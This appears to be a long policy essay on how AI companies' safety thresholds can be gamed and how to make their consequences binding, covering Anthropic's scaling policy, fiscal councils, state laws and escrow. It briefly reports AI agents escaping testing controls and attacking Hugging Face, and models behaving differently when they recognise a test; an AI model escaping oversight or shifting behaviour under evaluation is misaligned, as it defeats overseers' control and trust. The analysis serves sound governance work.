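An outsider can apply the same tests to an AI company. Suspicious signs include errors that mostly favour the company, estimates that bunch just below the threshold, and a bias that grows when more depends on the answer. An outsider can't see any of these patterns in a single estimate of 1.97 under a threshold of 2. If the true value is at the threshold and the errors are independent, an honest forecaster has only about a one in a thousand chance of giving ten estimates in a row below it. Publishing estimates frequently therefore makes gaming easier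 to detect.

### Chile's panels and Europe's fiscal councils

In 2000 Chile stopped letting its finance ministry make the judgments the ministry would be most tempted to skew. The government sets a target for the structural budget balance, which leaves out the effects of the business cycle and the price of copper, Chile's main export. It may run a larger deficit than the target only if output is below its long-run trend or copper is below its ten-year trend. Ministers could always claim that one of these was true, so two expert panels decide each year, one by estimating how far output is from its trend and the other by estimating the medium-term price of copper.

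When copper prices rose between 2003 and 2008, Chile's government saved most of the extra revenue despite intense pressure to spend it, so it could spend freely in the 2009 recession. Frankel credits the panels and reports that Chile's official forecasts for the year ahead were too pessimistic on average, by 0.8 percentage points for growth and 1.4 percent of GDP for the budget. But these averages cover 1977 to 2009, and the panels existed for only the last ten of those years. The savings are better evidence for the panels, because commodity exporters have usually spent such windfalls.

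Several European countries have fiscal councils, independent bodies that assess the government's budget, and some of these councils publish their own forecasts. Frankel and Schreger found that among euro countries in breach of the limit, official forecasts were less optimistic in those with such a council, by 2.7 percent of GDP one year ahead and 2.8 percent two years ahead. No EU government was legally required to use its council's forecast, so the prospect of being publicly contradicted may have been enough to restrain the official forecasts.

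Frankel and Schreger warn that governments that value honest forecasts may also be more willing to create a council. They could not explain why, among countries outside the euro with large deficits, having a council was associated with much more optimistic two-year forecasts. Only three of the 15 countries in this part of the study stayed outside the euro throughout, so a few unusual years may have produced this result.

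Chile's approach would especially suit the baseline in Anthropic's AI research threshold, which is the pace of progress expected without AI. Like trend output, that pace can't be observed. A company can attribute an acceleration to new staff or more computing power, just as a minister can blame a deficit on a temporary slump, and nobody can prove either wrong. An independent panel could set the baseline before the year begins, when nobody yet knows which figure would favor the company.

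AI companies still rely heavily on their own employees' judgment. The staff survey behind Anthropic's February 2026 finding covered only 16 people, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Asking employees was reasonable because they know the models best, but an outsider should note that the sample was small and that the respondents worked for Anthropic.

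A company can also skew outside reviews in its favor by choosing which ones are published. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and they changed none of their conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments. But a veto can mislead readers even if every published review is honest. If half of all reviews are critical and a company blocks half of the critical ones, only a third of the published reviews will be critical. Evaluators can help readers notice when a review is blocked by announcing each review before they start it.

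### Testing late or weakly

In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed several lapses in its first year under its scaling policy. It had completed its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's best performance, such as having it reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. Anthropic had also replaced the tasks that the policy specified for testing autonomy without amending the policy, although the policy may have required an amendment. It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk.

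The three-day delay was trivial, because even at ninefold growth a year, the policy's example of a normal pace, effective compute grows only about 2 percent in three days. But Anthropic responded by extending the interval between tests to six months so that they would not be rushed. Effective compute would then grow threefold between tests at the normal pace and ninefold at the doubled pace, which is more than the sixfold safety buffer in the first policy. A clause should therefore require a test after a stated amount of progress as well as after a stated time. Anthropic's first policy did this by requiring a test at every fourfold increase in effective compute.

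Weak elicitation can change a result more than a short delay. Suppose a model solves a task in 10 percent of single attempts. If it makes ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65 percent.

With a pass mark of 50 percent, the model fails if the tester allows one attempt and passes if the tester allows ten and keeps the best. Both results are accurate, so a report needs to include the number of attempts.

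Nothing in Anthropic's account shows an intention to avoid a threshold. Anthropic volunteered the information, said that the delay had improved the tests, and believed that the new tasks were a stronger assessment than the old ones. Only the missing techniques clearly made a model look less capable. Without the disclosure, an outsider might have noticed the omission only after release, if users got much better results from the model than Anthropic had. A company that repeatedly underestimates its models in this way deserves suspicion, even if it has a good excuse each time.

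Competent evaluators are also struggling to get clear results. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks METR used to test Claude Mythos Preview were 16 hours or longer. A model that would solve half of all such tasks would have a 19 percent chance of solving at most one of those five, and the same chance of solving at least four. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

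According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), models now score too close to the top of Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research for the tests to be informative. Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier. This looks like an honest error, because a company that wanted to hide the gap would hardly publish it, but the gap was just as dangerous as a deliberate one while it lasted.

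### Reporting the convenient figure

A company can also mislead readers with accurate results. In August 2026 Anthropic wrote "less than a factor of 2" where METR would have preferred "roughly two". The wording was defensible because Anthropic's central estimate was below 2, but a rule on rounding would have avoided the dispute, since METR's figure of 1.97 rounds to 2.0 at one decimal place.

A company has far more freedom if it can choose the method after seeing the results. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative analyses behind METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 fitted the data about equally well. A company that chose among them afterwards could defend almost any figure in that range.

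The same problem arises when a company has several indicators. Suppose the true acceleration is 2.2 and each indicator has a standard error of 0.3. One indicator has about a 25 percent chance of giving a figure below 2. If the company has five independent indicators, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.75⁵ = 76 percent.

A company that reports only the lowest figure will therefore usually appear to be below the threshold.

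Readers can detect some of this by comparing successive reports for dropped indicators and changed sentences. Zinner compared versions of Anthropic's share-offering papers and found that the 10 November version no longer included the statement that Anthropic had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Anthropic announced in the same filing that the threshold was met, which may explain the deletion. Outsiders can use such comparisons to decide what to ask about, but not to learn why the company made a change.

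### Splitting, renaming and redefining

A bound party can also change what is forecast without influencing the forecaster. Frankel describes how US politicians got around the independent Congressional Budget Office's forecasts by giving tax cuts false expiry dates while publicly saying they would extend the cuts. The office then had to forecast only a limited loss of revenue. If a tax cut costs $100 billion a year and officially ends after three years, a ten-year forecast shows a cost of $300 billion instead of $1 trillion. Governments can also move spending to agencies outside the official budget.

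An AI company could similarly ask a panel to assess only the first stage of a long training run, move research to a subsidiary, or call a new model an update of an old one. Outsiders might notice that supposedly separate projects share staff, chips or model weights. They could also compare what the company tells the panel with what it tells investors, because it might reveal its real plans in public, as the politicians did.

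Changing a definition has a similar effect. When Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that its AI research threshold meant doubled progress, not doubled productivity, it said this did not significantly change the policy's substance. The productivity reading would have made the threshold much easier to meet, given the speed-up its staff informally reported by October. The change is still defensible, because the earlier wording referred to years of AI progress. Anthropic also published a marked-up copy showing what had changed.

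A drafter can limit all these moves with a clause such as this:

> The forecast covers every project in which the company trains a model or supplies the weights, unpublished methods or research staff for training one, regardless of the project's name or owner. It assumes the company will carry out any plan it has described to employees or investors. A new definition takes effect when published, but the old one also applies for another twelve months.

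This wording may cover some harmless work with universities, which would make the forecast take more work. It may also keep a faulty definition in force for a year, so the evaluator should be able to end that period early if the old definition clearly no longer makes sense.

### Making the trigger fire

Some people gain if the trigger fires. Under OpenAI's old clause, a rival could have won OpenAI's help by exaggerating its own progress. A company might also exaggerate the danger of its models to advertise their power, or to bring about a pause that binds its competitors too. Governments may have similar reasons to overestimate their deficits. Canada did so from 1994 to 2004, perhaps to be sure of meeting its balanced-budget target. Frankel suggests that Sweden, which also tended to overestimate its deficits, may have made its finances look worse to stay out of the euro.

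Campaigners who want AI development to stop have a similar interest. Mowshowitz, who writes that "We could stop the labs", took METR's November study as evidence that AI may soon improve itself without much human help. His reading may still be right, and readers can allow for his preference because he states it openly. Cotra's view that the threshold had already been crossed looks like honest disagreement, since she disclosed her connection to METR and explained her reasoning. People can also exaggerate without any motive, as when AP summarised METR's finding without saying that it applied only to well-specified tasks.

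A clause should apply the same rules to those who want the trigger to fire as to those who don't. Forecasters should disclose any ties to the bound party, any shares in its rivals, and any public campaigning for a pause. Anyone could be allowed to submit evidence and request an inquiry, but only the named decider should rule on whether the trigger has been met. The decider also needs the power to dismiss repeated complaints that contain nothing new, or a rival could keep the bound party permanently under investigation.

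### Remedies and their limits

A company that fixes its methods in advance can't choose the most convenient one later. Before testing, it should publish the tasks, the number of attempts, the analysis and the rounding rule, or deposit them with the evaluator. But AI tests become outdated quickly, which was one reason Anthropic stopped choosing them in advance. The clause can allow a replacement if the company runs the old and new tests side by side at least once, so that readers can see how much of any change in results comes from switching tests.

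Using several indicators helps if the clause specifies how to combine them. In the earlier example, if a company can report the lowest of five figures, the reported figure will be wrongly below the threshold 76 percent of the time. If it must report the median, this falls to about 10 percent. Using the median also makes manipulating a single measure, such as pretraining loss, less useful. But if all five indicators use the same benchmarks, they may all be wrong together, so at least one should come from a different kind of evidence.

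Unannounced checks make it risky for a company to test weakly between scheduled reviews. Suppose a company tests carelessly in four months of the year. An evaluator who checks two months chosen at random has a 58 percent chance of hitting at least one careless month, and one who checks four has an 86 percent chance. The evaluator needs standing access, and a check that the company's staff must spend a week preparing for will not be a surprise.

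The company should keep dated copies of raw results, failed runs and earlier drafts so that someone can investigate later. METR set a good example in its review of Anthropic's February report by publishing both the original and the updated version and explaining the differences in an appendix. The evaluator can also get written answers from the company about how it ran its tests. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" for OpenAI's GPT-5, and OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. A company can lie in such answers, but its employees can compare them with what they saw.

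Employees will speak up only if doing so is safe. In February 2026 Anthropic expanded its channels for reporting breaches of its policy and gave staff a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. Asking informally helps because an employee who sees a weak test may not know whether it breaks a rule. The policy also covers retaliation. But internal channels offer little protection if the company's leaders are responsible for the breach, or if only three people could have known about it. Staff should therefore also be free to go directly to the outside evaluator, even with confidential information.

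The strongest remedy is to treat the trigger as met when evidence is missing, because the bound party then gains nothing by withholding it. Without exceptions, this rule would have triggered the consequence over Anthropic's three-day delay in 2024. A grace period of perhaps 14 days would prevent that, and the rule should not apply if someone other than the company caused the gap. The company might also submit a lot of weak evidence, so the evaluator must be able to declare it inadequate. Secrecy is harder to deal with, because some evidence could help competitors or attackers. The company should be allowed to keep such evidence from the public, but any evidence it also keeps from the evaluator should count as missing.

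## Making the consequence follow

A trigger can fire as its drafters intended and still change little. When Anthropic found in November 2026 that it had met its AI research threshold, its policy required almost nothing the company was not already doing.

### What Anthropic promised at the threshold

For each threshold, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists the company's own plans and, separately, recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says that, acting alone, it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations. The table compares the two lists for the AI research threshold.

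| Subject | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | Carry out ambitious research projects on security | Argue strongly that even top-tier states could not cause a catastrophe by stealing the weights |
| Insiders | Log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for problems | Argue strongly that even malicious staff with full access could not use the models to cause one |
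| Misaligned models | Assess Claude's behaviour systematically | Argue strongly that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own, allowing for evidence that AI may have manipulated |
| Misuse by customers | Become better at defeating its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to try | Argue strongly that even state-backed users gain no significant help |
| Outside checks | Have at least one outsider review its Risk Reports | Let third parties decide whether a developer's arguments are adequate |

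Anthropic's own list consists mostly of activities, while its recommendations require results. The company could complete its planned security projects and find that none of them would stop a foreign intelligence service. Its security recommendation would probably require something near RAND's level 4, the second-highest, which is meant to protect model weights against such attackers.

Anthropic had also done some of the work before the trigger fired. It had launched the security projects by April. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that on 6 October, five weeks before the finding, the company met its goal of becoming better than outsiders at defeating its safeguards against biological weapons. Preparing early is good practice, but it left less for the trigger to start. Anthropic describes the goals in its Roadmap, a public list of safety projects, as "not hard commitments".

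The finding should at least produce more information. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, so the next is due by February 2027. In that report, the company must discuss which thresholds it has crossed and, where relevant, whether it meets the recommended standards for them. Anthropic must also produce an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model already in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has analysed publicly, but a finding about future models does not trigger this requirement.

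### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic separated the lists because of a collective action problem. If a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic writes that this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic does promise to delay development and release in two situations. The first is when it has a model past the AI research threshold, or will imminently have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It will then wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make the same argument. Anthropic will then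 wait until its own precautions are at least as good. If a competitor merely adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

Neither promise to delay covers a close race with one careless competitor, which is the case that worries Anthropic most. The leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, by Amodei's own account, so clear evidence of a lasting lead will be rare. Strong evidence about every competitor is hard to get too. Suppose there are four, and Anthropic is 80 percent confident in the precautions of each. If these judgments are independent, its confidence in all four is

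0.8⁴ = 41 percent.

To be 90 percent confident in all four, it would need to be about 97 percent confident in each. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework instead requires safeguards but lets the company adjust them if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's. If nobody knows what rivals are doing, OpenAI has to keep its safeguards, whereas Anthropic does not have to add any. The weakness of OpenAI's version is that one rival's careless release is enough to trigger the exception.

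Anthropic's earlier policies worked more like OpenAI's. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund trace how Anthropic's escape clause widened. In 2023 it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024 it applied if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The 2026 rewrite made the lower level of protection the starting point.

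Conditional promises can also deadlock. If two companies each promise to match the other's safeguards, both can keep their promises without ever adding any. A drafter can avoid this by making each promise depend on the rivals' signatures instead of their existing practices. For example, four companies could agree to adopt a safeguard by 1 June if all four have signed by 1 March.

### The dispute over dropping the pause

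Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Most readers took this as a promise to pause if necessary. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has defended dropping the commitment. He argues that a company that paused alone, on ambiguous evidence, would look alarmist and encourage its rivals. He also thinks the commitment distorted Anthropic's judgment. Staff knew that declaring a higher threshold met could force a very damaging pause, and he felt enormous pressure to find that the models had not reached it. And in his experience, a company works harder toward ambitious but achievable goals than toward goals nobody knows how to reach.

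The November finding somewhat supports his second argument. Anthropic declared its threshold met based on expectations alone, which it might not have done if a long pause had followed automatically. But one case is weak evidence, especially as METR had published its study five days earlier. The argument also implies that a company judging its own threshold is most likely to make an honest finding when that finding requires the least of it. A drafter who wants a heavy consequence therefore needs someone outside the company to decide whether the threshold has been met.

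Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to the rewrite and then became more favourable. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. They note that leaving the promise in place and using the escape clause would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. But they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a promise to pause would have caused a public outcry, while a report that admits high risk and justifies going ahead will not. They also worried that other companies, eleven of which had adopted similar frameworks by then, would copy the weaker promises without the new reports.

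The competition argument is a good reason not to promise an indefinite pause, but a poor one for dropping promises that are easy to keep whatever rivals do. For example, the old policy required the company to explain misalignment risks at the lower AI research threshold. Writing that explanation would not have made it fall behind its rivals, yet it is now only a recommendation for the industry. Williams and Freund suggest other promises of this kind, such as minimum staffing for safety goals or board approval before the release of very capable models. Anthropic could also have promised a short delay. It chose a six-week delay in November, which shows that it could manage one, though Karnofsky would answer that nobody could have known in February whether November was the right time.

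### Laws that enforce a company's own policy

During the debate over an earlier California bill, the newsletter Transformer described three ways to enforce if-then commitments. Companies can enforce their own, governments can require companies to write commitments and keep them, or governments can write the commitments themselves. Transformer preferred the second, arguing that companies under pressure ignore voluntary promises but that nobody yet knew enough to put specific thresholds into law. California and New York have since taken that approach, and the European Union has gone slightly further.

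California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, including the thresholds they use, and to comply with it. The law doesn't set a threshold or prescribe a consequence, so the state can enforce only what the company wrote. It can penalise a company for not pausing if the framework promises a pause, but not if the framework promises only a report. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which a company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in every ten or eleven minutes. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a company isn't liable under this ban for an honest, reasonable forecast that turns out wrong.

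A company can also choose which promises to put in the document that the law covers. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties. Unless that framework also includes the AI research threshold and its consequences, California probably cannot enforce them under SB 53. The law's definition of a frontier model also limits its reach, because it starts at 10²⁶ training operations, and by Kaplan's account most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer.

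New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, similarly enforces a duty to publish and follow a policy. The legislature's original version would have set a substantive standard by banning the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

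The EU's code of practice comes closest to enforcing a threshold. Developers that sign its safety chapter must define risk levels and criteria for accepting them, and may continue developing or selling a model only if they judge that its risks meet those criteria. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level they have already reached. The estimate can be a range or a probability distribution. Signatories therefore have to write down the forecasts that a trigger needs. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act behind the code is binding. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order it to restrict or withdraw a model.

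But the companies still write the criteria, and even a firm legal duty can fail if its scope is unclear. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes a May 2026 incident involving the software package repository RubyGems that OpenAI did not report to the EU. The institute thinks uncertainty over what the Act requires companies to report may be part of the reason.

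### Claims made to investors and the public

Securities law penalises false statements about a company's safety policy, though it doesn't require the company to have one. American investors can sue a company if its registration statement for a share offering contains anything materially false or misleading, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Forecasts usually have some statutory protection, but Congress excluded those made in initial public offerings. In *Omnicare* (2015) the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion can mislead investors if the company omits important facts about how it reached it. A court could therefore examine the basis for Anthropic's finding about future models without deciding whether the forecast was right.

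These rules protect investors, who can recover only what they lost. If a company ignored a safety threshold and its share price rose as a result, its shareholders would have nothing to claim. Investors might sue after an accident brought the price down, but by then the promised action would be too late.

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI under its broader laws against unfair competition and public nuisance (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). In July, agents running on OpenAI's experimental models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The state alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it kept tests of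 such models under strict control and constant oversight, although it had ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the state was singling it out over a problem at every major laboratory, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

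The state is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation, and it alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each loss of control counted as one violation, the penalty would be a little over $200,000, although a court might instead count each person misled as a violation. The state also wants an order making OpenAI change its practices, which would matter much more. If the state wins, safety promises that aren't made under any statute will carry more legal weight.

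But liability for false claims falls hardest on companies that make strong claims. A prosecutor would struggle to sue a company for missing goals it had called "not hard commitments" from the start. Unless lawmakers also require a minimum level of protection, a cautious company lawyer will recommend promising less.

### The White House accord and Amodei's five principles

The newest American promises have no legal force. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It had no deadlines until 3 December. Each company now has until 31 December to hire an outside auditor and set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, but will face no penalty for missing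 the deadline (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

All four goals concern who will check the companies and how. None specifies what a company must do if an auditor finds a serious danger, but a later agreement could make the auditors' findings trigger a stated consequence.

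Amodei wants Congress to go much further. In his November essay, Amodei proposed five elements for legislation, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out in detail:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test each model, and the government could block its release, its training or its internal use.
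- Evaluators would work inside every frontier company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a much more capable model could help to build its successors.
- Further rules would moderate how fast AI improves across the industry.

The power to block a model would add the most to existing American law, because it would impose a consequence that the company had not chosen. Amodei would require a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Such a law would also ease the competition problem. In a passage Stanton quotes, Amodei warned that one company breaking ranks could endanger everyone, however safely the others behaved.

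Anthropic has adopted a small version of the speed limit. It waits 14 days after training each model before letting it do research aimed at making future models more capable. The wait is automatic and does not depend on a forecast, but it is mild. If the company produced a new model every 90 days and could do nothing during the wait, the cycle would lengthen to 104 days and progress would slow by about 13 percent. The real effect is smaller because researchers can use the previous model in the meantime. The wait would have to be 90 days, as long as the original cycle, to cancel a doubling of speed.

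The Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised AI legislation. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs whom Stanton quotes, expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass. Drafters should therefore not count on a federal law to impose the consequence soon.

### Making action the default

A bound party often escapes its promise by doing nothing. A drafter can prevent this by making the consequence begin automatically unless somebody stops it. Suppose seven trustees vote independently, and each is equally likely to favour or oppose a pause. A pause that needs five votes to begin will begin 23 percent of the time, while one that begins unless five trustees vote to stop it will begin 77 percent of the time. The reversed veto in the Iran deal worked the same way.

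In 2011, the US Congress ordered $1.2 trillion of automatic spending cuts over about a decade if a committee failed to agree on savings. The cuts were meant to be so painful to both parties that neither would let them happen. The committee failed, and the cuts began in March 2013. Congress then relaxed the spending limits four times between 2013 and 2019. The cuts took effect despite the deadlock, but Congress could still weaken them once a majority wanted to. An AI company's board can change its policy much more easily than Congress can pass a law.

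Another option is escrow, in which a neutral agent holds the company's money until stated conditions are met. If the company doesn't pause within 14 days of a finding, it loses the deposit. A $1 billion deposit will not persuade a company to accept a pause that costs it $3 billion, but a $4 billion deposit would be large enough, so the amount has to grow with the business. If the company's capital costs it 10 percent a year and the deposit earns 4 percent, holding $4 billion in escrow costs $240 million a year. As with any costly way out of a commitment, the deposit should be large enough to outweigh ordinary temptation but small enough that the company would give it up in a real emergency.

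The deposit also gives the company more reason to deny that the trigger has been met, because it stands to lose another $4 billion. Escrow therefore makes sense only if an outsider decides whether the trigger has been met, and the forfeited money should not go to anyone who can influence that decision. A gentler version uses the deposit to pay for the promised safeguards, as the UN's flood fund set money aside before the rivers rose. The company then loses nothing by admitting the danger and can't claim it has no money for the response.

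Legislators could go further by licensing companies to train or run their most capable models for only six months at a time. Before each renewal, a company would have to show that the trigger had not been met. If the evidence was inconclusive, the licence would lapse. Some current proposals would instead let developers proceed by default. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) describes a proposed federal framework that would require the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate models before release. But the centre could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluation was late.

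Suppose an agency finishes 70 of 100 evaluations on time, and one model in 20 is dangerous. If companies can release a model when its evaluation is late, one or two dangerous models are released unchecked, whereas if they have to wait, about 28 safe models are delayed. Requiring companies to wait is better if releasing one dangerous model does more harm than delaying 19 safe ones, which is likely if the danger is a catastrophe and the delay lasts a few weeks. It also gives companies a reason to lobby for a well-staffed agency instead of a weak one.

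Under US administrative law, a federal licence for a continuing activity does not expire while an agency is considering a timely application to renew it. The licence for a reactor at the Indian Point nuclear plant, near New York City, was due to end in September 2013. The operator had applied for renewal in 2007, so the reactor kept running under the old licence until regulators granted a new one in 2018. A law that relied on licences lapsing would have to rule out this extension explicitly.

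### When a company revises its promise

No default is secure if the company can rewrite the policy before the consequence takes effect. Anthropic changed its threshold definitions four times in 2026. The table draws on Anthropic's update log and on Williams and Freund.

| Version | Effective date | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 24 February | Replaced two AI research thresholds with one, based on the higher | Part of the general rewrite |
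| 3.1 | 2 April | Specified doubled progress, excluding doubled productivity | Readers had found the wording unclear |
| 3.3 | 26 May | Revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | To track the danger of concern more closely |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Excluded a steady or slowing pace, even if AI made it much faster than it would otherwise have been | Such a pace might not lead to further acceleration |

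The reasons are plausible, but all three changes to the AI research threshold made it harder to meet, at least compared with the reading of the old wording that was easier to meet. If honest corrections were equally likely to go either way, all three would go in that direction one time in eight, so the pattern alone is weak evidence of gaming.

The timing is more troubling. Version 3.0 removed the lower AI research threshold two weeks after Anthropic said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed it. Version 3.4 took effect a week before 15 July, the date by which METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed even the new threshold. But Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite since February 2025. Anthropic also declared the stricter threshold met in November, when it could have redefined it again, and still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December.

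Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so it doesn't have to give any advance notice. SB 53 gives a developer 30 days after a material change to its legally required framework to publish and justify the change. A notice period of perhaps 60 days would let critics object while the company could still reconsider.

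Readers also need to see what changed. Anthropic published marked-up copies for versions 3.1 to 3.4, but not for version 3.0, the largest revision. A marked-up copy shows changes in wording, but outsiders cannot tell from it whether those changes affect the result. The company should therefore apply the old and new definitions to its current evidence and publish both results, so that readers can see if the revision changes whether the trigger fires.

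Any loosening of a commitment should require the consent of someone outside management. At Anthropic, the independent Trust is the obvious choice, but it can currently only advise on changes to the policy. Tightening a commitment needs no such consent, since a company is unlikely to try to escape a promise by making it stricter.

The hardest rule to draft is a ban on loosening once the trigger is near. People examine a definition most carefully when it is about to matter, so they often find real mistakes at exactly that point. A complete ban would preserve those mistakes, while a company free to correct them could also remove the parts that it finds inconvenient. A clause could combine the four tests as follows:

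> Anthropic publishes any change to a threshold or its consequence at least 60 days before the change takes effect, with a marked-up copy and the result of applying the old and new versions to current evidence. A change that makes a threshold harder to meet or weakens its consequence requires the Trust's consent. If the latest published probability of meeting the threshold within 12 months is above 10 percent, the outside evaluator must also agree that the old version was mistaken.

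The 10 percent level suits a trigger set at 20 percent because it protects the definition before the forecast reaches the trigger. Version 3.4 would probably have needed the evaluator's agreement, and might well have received it, since METR could have judged whether a steady pace should count. Anthropic would have had to wait two months and say whether its models met the old definition. The clause must also apply to changes to itself, or the company could repeal it and then loosen the threshold.
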